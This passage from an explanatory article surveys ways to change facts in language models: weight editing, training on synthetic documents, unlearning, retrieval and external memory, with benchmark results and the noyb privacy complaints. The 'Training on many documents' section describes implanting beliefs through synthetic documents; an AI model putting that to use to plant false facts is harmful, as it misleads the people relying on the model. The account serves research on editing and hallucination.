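Li, Xu and Xu's ALOE method is designed to control when an edit takes effect. It gives each edit an "address", a vector that opens a gate in one feed-forward layer only when the current activations point in a similar direction. When the gate is open, the layer adds a second vector that carries the new fact. Across three models and three benchmarks, ALOE produced 95.5–99.9% of the new answers, with locality between 98.1% and 100%. It scored only 22–47% on rephrased questions, so a user who words the question differently will often get the old answer. In a sample of edits, the gates opened to 0.86 on average for the original wording and to 0.06 for rephrasings.

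*KLOD* (Jeong, Kim and Kang, 2026) improves fine-tuning by addressing a fault in the ordinary loss, which rewards the model for raising the new answer's probability ever closer to 100% and does not restrict what happens to the other tokens. The method stops raising the new answer's probability once it reaches 85%, and it keeps the other tokens in their original proportions. If French, German and Italian had 80%, 15% and 5% before an edit to "English", they should share the remaining 15% as 12%, 2.25% and 0.75%.

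The table compares it with an earlier form of fine-tuning and with AlphaEdit, each after 3,000 CounterFact edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct. General ability is the average score on five standard tests, and the unedited model averaged 62.1%.

| Method | New answer | Rephrased question | Locality | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 80.3% | 59.4% | 15.8% | 25.5% |
| Earlier fine-tuning (LocFT-BF) | 99.8% | 55.8% | 1.9% | 41.9% |
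| KLOD | 99.7% | 47.4% | 44.8% | 60.8% |

KLOD preserves far more than the earlier method but does somewhat worse on rephrased questions. Jeong and colleagues used teacher forcing for the first two columns, although they also report tests without it. Both fine-tuning methods train on all the edits together, in several passes, so the results do not show how well they would work if corrections arrived one at a time.

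On zsRE, KLOD scored above 86% on new answers, rephrasings and locality. But CounterFact's locality test is harder because its questions are about similar subjects. Editing now works tolerably well for someone who has a few hundred corrections to make and doesn't need to protect closely related facts. A general assistant would need scores above 90% on both rephrasings and neighbouring facts after thousands of edits, and none of these results reach that.

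### What else should change?

Even a perfect editing method would need instructions about how far an edit should reach. Cohen and colleagues give the example of an edit that moves Rome from Italy to France. The Colosseum should presumably move too, and perhaps the language spoken in the city should change. It is much less clear whether the edit should also give Italy a new capital or add a war or treaty that changed the border.

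*Fundamental Problems with Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) lists twelve open problems, several of which come from how researchers define the task. One is that a single changed fact is compatible with many different worlds, and the edit request leaves open which one the user means. Often the link between two facts is only probabilistic. A person whose mother tongue is English was probably not born in Bordeaux, but may have been.

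This creates a conflict between the usual scores. Suppose an edit makes the model treat Darrieux as a native speaker of English, and the model also becomes less sure that she was born in France. A test of consequences could count this as sensible reasoning, while a test of locality could count it as damage. To set a definite standard, Hase and colleagues built a partly artificial set of facts with known probabilities and calculated what an ideal reasoner would conclude from each edit. The language model they edited fell well short of that standard.

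The problem is worst for the invented falsehoods in CounterFact, because there is no record of what else would be true if they were. Real corrections are easier. When a new prime minister takes office, for example, the other facts that change are on record, and someone can list them.

### Training on many documents

Another way to change a fact is to train the model on many documents that take the new fact for granted. A developer has a language model write these documents, such as news reports, encyclopedia entries and discussions, then trains the target model on them with the ordinary next-token loss. Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments with varied biographies suggest why this should work better than repeating one sentence.

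In *Believe It or Not* (2025), Slocum, Minder and colleagues tested how deeply such facts take hold. They checked whether a model used an implanted fact in related tasks, including estimates several steps removed from it, and whether it kept to the fact when challenged or told to examine its own answer. They also used linear probes to test whether the model's activations for the fact resembled those for facts it had learned in the ordinary way.

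Prompting and targeted edits to the weights did not implant facts deeply by these measures. Training on synthetic documents often did, and the resulting beliefs behaved much like genuine knowledge, except when the facts contradicted basic knowledge of the world. Those beliefs were less robust, and probes could distinguish them from true ones. This limit matters little when correcting an outdated rule, since the correction fits with everything else the model has learned.

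The method takes longer than a three-second edit, and further training on new facts carries its own risk. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), Gekhman, Yona and colleagues first identified which facts a model already knew, then trained it on question-and-answer sets with different shares of unfamiliar facts. The model learned the unfamiliar facts more slowly. As it learned them, it gave more wrong answers to other questions, roughly in proportion to the number of unfamiliar facts it had learned.

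One explanation is that, along with the new facts, the model learned to answer whether or not it had the information, because the training repeatedly required answers it had no basis for. Stopping the training early greatly reduced the harm but left most of the unfamiliar examples unlearned.

Later work also points to interference. Zucchet and colleagues found that training a model on new people quickly damaged what it had stored about earlier ones. In the 2025 paper *How New Data Permeates LLM Knowledge and How to Dilute It*, Sun and colleagues found that a newly learned fact can leak into unrelated answers. The leak was larger when the model had given the fact's key word a very low probability beforehand. Adding text that introduces the word in easier steps reduced the leak by at least half, as did discarding the largest weight changes. Both results favour training on varied documents over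 bare questions and answers, though such training still has side effects.

### Removing what a model has learned

Deleting a fact is a stricter task than replacing it. Unlearning has a precise definition, which compares the altered model with one that never saw the data. Let $A(D)$ be the model that results from training on a dataset $D$, and let $U$ be a procedure that tries to remove the part $F$. Training involves chance, so both sides are distributions over possible models, and exact unlearning requires

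$$U\big(A(D),F\big)\;\sim\;A(D\setminus F)$$

The right-hand side is the model retrained from scratch without $F$. Retraining meets the definition automatically, but it takes far too much compute to repeat for every request. For large models, researchers therefore look for procedures that need less compute and judge them by how closely the resulting model behaves like a retrained one.

The definition concerns data, not facts. If a developer retrains a model without one encyclopedia's article on Adolphe Adam, the model will still learn from other texts that he died in Paris. To remove the fact, the developer would have to find every document that states or implies it.

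Many unlearning methods only suppress information. The model declines to answer, or a filter blocks the reply, but the information stays in the weights. Asking the model ordinary questions cannot show whether the information was suppressed or deleted. Calderon and colleagues found that current models fail to state many facts that they can still reproduce in the right context, and the same could be true of a model after unlearning. Knowledge that developers believed they had removed often returns, which suggests that much of it was still there.

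A developer can avoid the problem by leaving the material out of the training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) with knowledge that could help someone make biological weapons. They filtered such texts from the training data and trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The resulting models lacked the targeted knowledge and showed no loss of unrelated abilities. They were also more than ten times as resistant to deliberate attempts to restore the knowledge as models that had safeguards added after training.

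After filtering, the models could still use dangerous information if it appeared in the prompt. The developer also has to choose which topic to filter before training. This may be feasible for a branch of biology, but it does not help a person who discovers a false statement about themselves in a finished model.

### The noyb complaints

Two complaints by noyb, a privacy organisation based in Vienna, concern that situation. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and to take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate data without delay. It also gives people the right to demand a correction and to learn what data an organisation holds about them.

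In April 2024, noyb complained to the Austrian data protection authority on behalf of a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT repeatedly got wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI said it could not correct the date. It said it could block certain information for prompts containing the person's name, but only by blocking everything else about the person too. This would be a broad form of suppression, as the term is used above.

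The second complaint, filed with the Norwegian authority in March 2025, concerned a man with no criminal record who had asked ChatGPT about himself and read that he had murdered two of his children. The answer also included correct details, such as his home town and how many children he had. By the time of the complaint, ChatGPT could search the web and no longer produced the false claim. noyb argued that the false information might remain inside the model, and asked the authority to order OpenAI to delete the output and adjust the model to stop producing such results.

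Editing could probably correct the date of birth in the first case, though the tests above give little assurance that the correction would hold for every wording of the question. In the Norwegian case, the training data probably contained no document accusing the man of murder, so there would be no text to remove. A model retrained without any mention of him would have even less information about him and could produce a different false claim when asked. Training a model to decline questions about people it has no information on would address the cause more directly.

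## Does it help to keep facts outside the model's weights?

A developer can also correct a chatbot without changing its weights, by giving it a document with the right information whenever someone asks. This is called retrieval, and it works very well for short factual questions. GPT-5 answered about half of the SimpleQA questions correctly in Kalai and colleagues' test. With thinking and web search, GPT-5 has reached 95.1%, according to *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026). An estimated 3% of the benchmark's answers are wrong, so there is almost no room for improvement. Long answers are harder, as are questions where the documents contradict what the model learned in training.

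### From question to answer

Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) gave the method its usual name in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They prepared their system's store in advance by splitting Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words each and using an encoder network to turn each passage into a vector. The system keeps these vectors in an index, which can quickly find the ones most similar to any other vector.

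When a question arrives, a second encoder turns it into a vector too. The index returns the $k$ passages whose vectors have the largest dot products with it. The language model then reads the question together with each passage and predicts an answer. If $x$ is the question, $z$ a passage and $y$ an answer of $N$ tokens, the system computes

$$p(y\mid x)\approx\sum_{z\,\in\,\text{top }k}p(z\mid x)\prod_{i=1}^{N}p(y_i\mid x,z,y_1,\dots,y_{i-1}),\qquad p(z\mid x)\propto e^{d(z)\cdot q(x)}$$

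Here $d(z)$ is the passage's vector and $q(x)$ is the question's. The product is the ordinary next-token calculation, with the passage added to the text so far.

Suppose someone asks where Adolphe Adam died, and the index returns two passages. The one from his biography has a dot product of 2.0 with the question, and the one about his ballet *Giselle* has a dot product of 1.15. Exponentiating and normalizing these scores gives weights of 0.7 and 0.3. If the model gives "Paris" a probability of 95% after reading the biography and 60% after reading about the ballet, the combined probability is 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.6, or 84.5%. Lewis and colleagues trained the question encoder and the language model together, so training rewarded the encoder for finding passages that made the right answer more probable.

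Later systems mostly skip the sum and put several passages into the prompt at once. Current assistants also search more than once. The model generates a query as part of its thinking, a program runs it and adds the results to the text, and the model can then open a page or write another query. Repeated searching helps when one search depends on the result of another. For example, to find the headquarters of the company that employs *WALL-E*'s creator, the model first has to find out who created the film.

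### Correcting, deleting and citing

Retrieval makes it easy to correct a fact, because someone can replace the document that contains it. Lewis and colleagues tested this by building one index from Wikipedia in December 2016 and another from December 2018, then using the same model with each index to answer questions about 82 world leaders who had changed between the two dates. Accuracy was 70% for the 2016 leaders with the 2016 index, 68% for the 2018 leaders with the 2018 index, and at most 12% when the index and the leaders came from different years. Replacing the index made all the corrections at once, and since no weight changed, it could not damage what the model had stored about anything else.

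You can delete a document and check that the index no longer returns it, but the model's weights may still hold the facts it contained. On Natural Questions, Lewis and colleagues' model answered correctly 11.8% of the time even when none of the retrieved passages contained the answer. A company that has to stop a chatbot from stating something about a person therefore can't rely on deleting the document, although that is enough if the claim comes only from there.

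The system can also show which documents it used, which a model relying on its weights alone cannot do. However, the model still writes the sentence that cites the document, and that sentence may claim more than the document supports. Retrieval also does little to help list every fact about a subject, as a database can, because the index returns only the few best passages, which may not cover everything.

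### When documents and weights disagree

Suppose a minister leaves office after a model's training has ended. From its weights, the model gives the former minister's name a probability of 0.7 and the new minister's 0.2. A predictor that used only the store would give them 0.1 and 0.9. The simplest way to combine the two predictors is a weighted average in which the store has a share of $\lambda$:

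$$p(\text{former})=0.7(1-\lambda)+0.1\lambda,\qquad p(\text{new})=0.2(1-\lambda)+0.9\lambda$$

The new minister's name is more probable than the former minister's when $0.2+0.7\lambda$ is greater than $0.7-0.6\lambda$, which requires a share $\lambda$ above 0.5/1.3, or about 0.38. At a share of 0.25, the former minister's name still has a probability of 55%, compared with 37.5% for the new minister's, even though the store strongly supports the new one.

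The threshold depends on the margins by which the weights and the store favour their answers. If the weights favour the old answer by a margin of $a$ and the store favours the new one by a margin of $b$, the store needs a share of more than $a/(a+b)$. An old fact that appeared in thousands of training documents might have a margin of 0.9, which would raise the threshold in this example to 0.53. If many of the retrieved pages are out of date, the store's margin might shrink to 0.1, which would raise the threshold to 0.83 with the original weights.

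A transformer has no setting for $\lambda$. Attention brings in words from the document, other parts of the network supply stored knowledge, and the balance depends on training and on the question. The model might also combine the two sources differently, for example by treating them as independent evidence and multiplying their probabilities. The new minister would then get 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 and the former one 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07, or 72% and 28% after rescaling to sum to 100%.

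In 2024, *ClashEval* by Wu, Wu and Zou tested whether models trust a document over their own knowledge, using documents altered to give false answers to more than 1,200 questions. Models of that time replaced their own correct answer with the document's false one more than 60% of the time. They did so less often when the false answer was implausible, and more often when they had been unsure of their own. This pattern is sensible, but it also means that an outdated answer is hardest to correct when the model is most confident in it.

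### Searching for what one already believes

When a model writes its own search queries, its weights also influence which documents it sees. The Decoder's *AI search agents often confirm what they already know* describes a 2026 study of this effect by researchers at the Harbin Institute of Technology and Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media company. They tested eleven models, mostly on BrowseComp, a benchmark of difficult questions that should require combining information from several web pages.

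With all search tools removed, MiniMax M2.5 still answered 44.5% of the questions correctly. Kimi K2.6 answered 62% of a Chinese version. A high score on such a benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a model is good at research. (Some of the answers may have come from discussions of the benchmark in the training text.)

The researchers then restored the search tools but removed every document that supported the right answer. Every model they tested this way did worse than it had without tools. MiniMax M2.5 fell from 44.5% to 8.0%, and Kimi K2.6 from 25.5% to 2.3%.

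To see why, the researchers examined the searches. More than half of the queries came from the model's reasoning rather than from anything it had found, and this share rose to 70–80% as a search went on. When relevant evidence appeared in the results, four models used it only 25–32% of the time. The researchers conclude that the models mainly use the web to confirm answers they already have.

That conclusion fits the queries better than it fits the drop in accuracy. If the documents had not affected the model's answers, its accuracy would have stayed at 44.5%. MiniMax M2.5 instead abandoned most of its right answers when the search results contained no support for them, so the results had a large influence. This might be reasonable on the open web, where failing to find any supporting page is some evidence against an answer, but the experiment had removed exactly the pages that a normal search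 would have found. An unsuccessful search may also distract the model or end before the model gives an answer.

The study's other benchmark, LiveBrowseComp, is a better test of searching. Each of its 335 questions depends on at least one fact from the 90 days before the question was written. The facts come from sources such as film databases, registers of security flaws and earthquake catalogues, and the researchers left out events that made world news. The models could have learned very little of this in training, and according to The Decoder, their performance dropped sharply.

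The web may also be wrong, or may not yet contain the answer. In February 2026, Full Fact began asking several Gemini models, Grok and ChatGPT about claims it was about to fact-check, then repeating the questions after it published each article. In the first five months, it found 39 major errors. For example, most of the models said that an AI-generated image of a Ryanair cabin window was real. Some errors disappeared within days of the fact check, and the corrected answers often cited it. Retrieval should allow this kind of rapid correction without any change to the weights.

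Other answers stayed wrong after publication, in one case because of the source. A Gemini model correctly answered that there were no reports of Prince William challenging the mayor of London over the city's priorities, but falsely added that King Charles had intervened in London's affairs, citing the sort of fake news pages that Full Fact often debunks. The trial's 39 errors show that a model with access to current documents still has to distinguish reliable ones from unreliable ones, though they don't measure how often chatbots are wrong about ordinary questions, because the trial used claims already suspected of being false.

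### Real references that do not support the claim

HalluHard tests whether models' claims match the sources they cite. It has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on legal cases, research questions and official medical guidelines, and 200 on coding. The research questions come from the abstracts of papers published up to 2023, half of which have 5 to 30 citations and half more than 1,000. After each of the model's first two answers, another language model reads the conversation and writes a follow-up question, so each conversation has three turns. Every question includes an instruction to support factual claims with citations in the text.

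A language model grades the answers in the first three domains. It extracts individual claims, searches the web for the cited sources, and reads their full texts, including PDFs. It then checks whether the reference is correct and whether the source supports the claim. A claim that fails either check counts as hallucinated. In coding, where citations are rare, a whole response counts as hallucinated if it installs or imports something that doesn't exist or calls a nonexistent function.

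To limit the cost, Fan and colleagues used 100 questions from each of the first three domains and checked up to five claims per answer. They used all 200 coding questions. The table gives hallucination rates in percent for some of the models.

| Model | Average | Legal | Medical | Research | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 85.1 | 77.3 | 95.3 | 96.9 | 71.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 61.9 | 46.0 | 85.9 | 84.1 | 31.7 |
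| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.0 | 44.8 | 85.6 | 84.0 | 25.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 30.2 | 33.0 | 29.2 | 29.6 | 29.0 |
| GPT-5.2, thinking | 53.8 | 33.5 | 74.0 | 75.3 | 32.2 |
| GPT-5.2, thinking, with search | 38.2 | 35.6 | 48.8 | 52.6 | 15.8 |

A true statement counts as hallucinated if its citation is wrong or the cited source does not contain it, so a rate of 60% does not mean that 60% of the claims were false. Few people could cite medical guidelines accurately from memory, so the scores without search partly reflect an unusually hard task.

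Search halved the average rate for Claude Opus 4.5 and reduced it by about 30% for GPT-5.2. But GPT-5.2's rate on legal cases rose from 33.5% to 35.6%, and Claude Opus 4.5's rate on coding rose from 25.7% to 29.0%. With about 1,500 legal claims and 600 coding responses, increases this small could be due to chance.

For the research questions, Fan and colleagues reported how often claims failed each of the two tests. Search cut false references from 38.6% to 7.0% of Claude Opus 4.5's claims, and unsupported content from 83.9% to 29.5%. Unsupported content fell more in percentage points, by 54 compared with 32 for false references. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* reported that it fell much less, which is true only as a proportion.

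The count of unsupported content appears to include most claims with a false reference, since a nonexistent source cannot support anything. Subtracting the rate of false references from the overall hallucination rate gives the share of claims that cited real sources that didn't support them.

| Research questions | False reference | Real reference, unsupported claim | Share of real references that do not support the claim |
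|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 45.4% | 74% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | 22.6% | 24% |
| GPT-5.2, thinking | 28.1% | 47.2% | 66% |
| GPT-5.2, thinking, with search | 6.4% | 46.2% | 49% |

Search cut false references by about four fifths in both models. For GPT-5.2, the share of claims with a real reference that didn't support them hardly changed. Search gave the model more real papers to cite, but about half of its citations to them still didn't support the claim. A reader who checked only that the papers existed would miss most of the errors.

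Part of the reason is that many research papers are available mainly as PDF files, which the models could not open directly from the search results. GPT-5.2 cited research papers more often, while Claude Opus 4.5 cited more encyclopedic sources, which are easier to read in full. The difference between the two models may therefore be due more to which pages they could read than to how faithfully they reported them.

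The grader also makes mistakes. On about 120 claims from ten answers, it agreed with two human annotators 97.0% of the time about references and 87.9% about content, while the annotators agreed with each other about content 92.5% of the time. If the grader's errors were equally likely in both directions, Claude Opus 4.5's true rate of unsupported content would be about 23% with search, rather than the published 29.5%, and about 95% without search, rather than 83.9%. Search would then help more than the published figures show. Checking citations by hand is slow, though, and the annotators needed around ten hours for those ten answers, or about five minutes per claim.

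Errors also carried over within conversations. In the three domains with citations, hallucination rates rose in later turns, and 3% to 20% of the incorrect references from the first turn reappeared. In coding, the rate fell, probably because the questions narrowed from building a whole program to fixing one function.

On legal cases, thinking at the lowest effort setting reduced GPT-5.2's rate from 46.4% to 28.8%. The rate rose to 33.5% at the default setting and fell to 25.7% at the highest. With more effort, the model cited more sources but also made more claims, each of which could be wrong. Claude Opus 4.5's rate stayed near 45% at every setting.

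In a separate experiment with 350 short questions, models declined questions about invented artworks and papers more often than questions about obscure real ones, for which they tended to make up details. Fan and colleagues suggest that obscure subjects leave enough traces in the training text to encourage a guess. This resembles Anthropic's finding that a familiar name can suppress a refusal. Letting a model decide when to search is therefore risky, because it may not search for the facts it most needs to look up.

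The models in HalluHard were current at the start of 2026, and newer ones with better access to documents may score differently. But models were citing real sources for claims those sources don't support before the benchmark existed, and specialised products do it too. HalluHard took most of its legal questions from *Hallucination-Free?* (2025), in which Magesh and colleagues tested legal research tools that retrieve cases and statutes from their publishers' own databases. The study counted an answer as hallucinated if it was wrong or cited a source that did not support it. By this measure, tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters hallucinated on 17% to 33% of questions in 2024, compared with 43% for GPT-4 without such a database. The databases improved the answers, but the tools still sometimes retrieved the wrong case or misread the right one.

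### Models with a separate memory

Retrieval usually adds documents to a model that already stores many facts in its weights. Some researchers have instead tried to build the model around a separate memory, so that the weights have less to store.

The 2019 system kNN-LM, from *Generalization through Memorization* by Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues, uses a weighted average like the one in the example of the minister. Its store has an entry for every position in a body of text. Each entry pairs the model's activations at that point with the token that came next. To predict a token, the system finds the entries with the most similar activations and gives a higher weight to closer ones. It then averages the result with the model's own prediction:

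$$p(w\mid x)=\lambda\,p_{\text{kNN}}(w\mid x)+(1-\lambda)\,p_{\text{LM}}(w\mid x)$$

Suppose two of the three nearest entries lead to "Paris", at distances of 1 and 2, and the third leads to "Lyon", at a distance of 2. Weighting each entry by $e^{-1}$ or $e^{-2}$, according to its distance, gives "Paris" 79% and "Lyon" 21%. If the model alone gives "Paris" 40%, combining the two predictions with a share of 0.25 for the store raises "Paris" to about 50%.

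The store can replace a lot of training. A model trained on 100 million tokens, with a store of 3 billion tokens, predicted Wikipedia text better than a model trained on all 3 billion. Developers can also add or remove entries without changing any weights. But on Wikipedia text, the system worked best when the store had a 0.25 share in the prediction, and at that share the former minister would still be the top prediction. The system also has to search the store for every token it predicts. A store for about 100 million tokens, with 1,024 numbers per entry, contains over 100 billion numbers before compression.

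RETRO, a DeepMind system that Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues introduced in 2021, searches less often. It divides the text into chunks of 64 tokens, finds similar chunks in a database of up to 2 trillion tokens, and feeds them, along with the text that followed each one, into extra attention layers. RETRO predicted text about as well as GPT-3 with 25 times fewer parameters, but it also needs an index of some 31 billion chunks. The database holds ordinary text, so people can read and edit it. However, training still uses the normal loss on every token, so the weights can still store the same facts, and a corrected passage may conflict with them.

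Zhao and colleagues (2025) addressed this duplication in *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*. They marked facts in the training text and moved them to a database of triples. Where a sentence says that Adolphe Adam died in Paris, the marked version contains a query for his place of death just before "Paris", followed by the value that the database returns. The model learns to write the query, but training leaves the returned value out of the loss:

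$$L=-\sum_{t\notin V}\log p(w_t\mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})$$

$V$ is the set of positions where returned values appear. A wrong prediction of "Paris" at these positions adds nothing to the loss, so training doesn't push the model to store it in the weights. When the trained model writes about Adam, it generates the query, a program looks up the answer, and the model continues from it.

Correcting a fact now means overwriting one field, and deleting it means removing one triple. Unlike in ordinary retrieval, the weights should contain little that would let the model reproduce the deleted fact. Zhao and colleagues reported that these models, though small, were competitive with much larger ones on standard benchmarks. They also found that, on an unlearning benchmark, removing entries from the database made the model lose the targeted facts without harming its other abilities.

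The method has drawbacks. Another model has to mark the facts in the training text, and any fact it misses stays in the normal training loss, so the main model can still learn it in its weights. Each look-up interrupts the writing of an answer. The main model also has to phrase each query to match a database entry, and knowledge that doesn't fit a triple, such as why a treaty failed, remains in the weights. The experiments used models with only a few hundred million parameters, so it is still uncertain how well the method works in a large general assistant.

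DeepSeek's memory system, Engram, works at a much larger scale but stores a different kind of information. In *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (2026), Cheng, Zeng and colleagues added a huge table of vectors to a transformer. At certain layers, a program uses the last two or three tokens to calculate positions in the table and fetches the vectors stored there. A gate then controls how much of them is added to the activations. The network therefore does not need several layers to work out that "Princess of Wales" is a fixed phrase. In the researchers' tests, models did best when about a fifth to a quarter of the parameters available for specialised storage went to the table.

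A 27-billion-parameter model with an Engram table outperformed a model of the same size without one on tests of both knowledge and reasoning. When the researchers switched the table off after training, the model kept only 29–44% of its performance on tests of factual knowledge, but 81–93% on reading comprehension. Much of what the model needed to recall facts was therefore in the table or depended on it.

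Engram's entries are much harder to edit than triples, because training sets the vectors, which people cannot read, and several phrases can share the same position. Its advantage is that the table can be kept in cheaper memory, since the positions depend only on the tokens and the computer can work out in advance which entries it will need. With a table of 100 billion parameters stored this way, the model ran less than 3% slower.

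| System | What moves out of the shared weights | Can someone edit an entry? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| kNN-LM | Examples of which token followed which context | Yes, but the weights may outweigh it | A search for every token, and a very large store |
| RETRO | Passages of text | Yes, but the weights may also hold the fact | An index of billions of chunks |
| Limited memory models | Individual facts as triples | Yes, one field at a time | Marking the training text, and a look-up for each fact |
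| Engram | Vectors for short sequences of tokens | Not by reading and overwriting it | A large table in the computer's memory |

All four systems predict the next token, but they differ greatly in where they store knowledge and how easily someone can change it. Next-token prediction alone therefore does not lead to entangled storage. Entanglement depends on whether the network can keep facts outside its weights, and on whether the training loss rewards storing them in the weights. RETRO added an external database but kept a loss that rewards memorizing facts. The limited memory models also use a database, but their loss, which still scores next-token predictions, skips the tokens that the database supplies.
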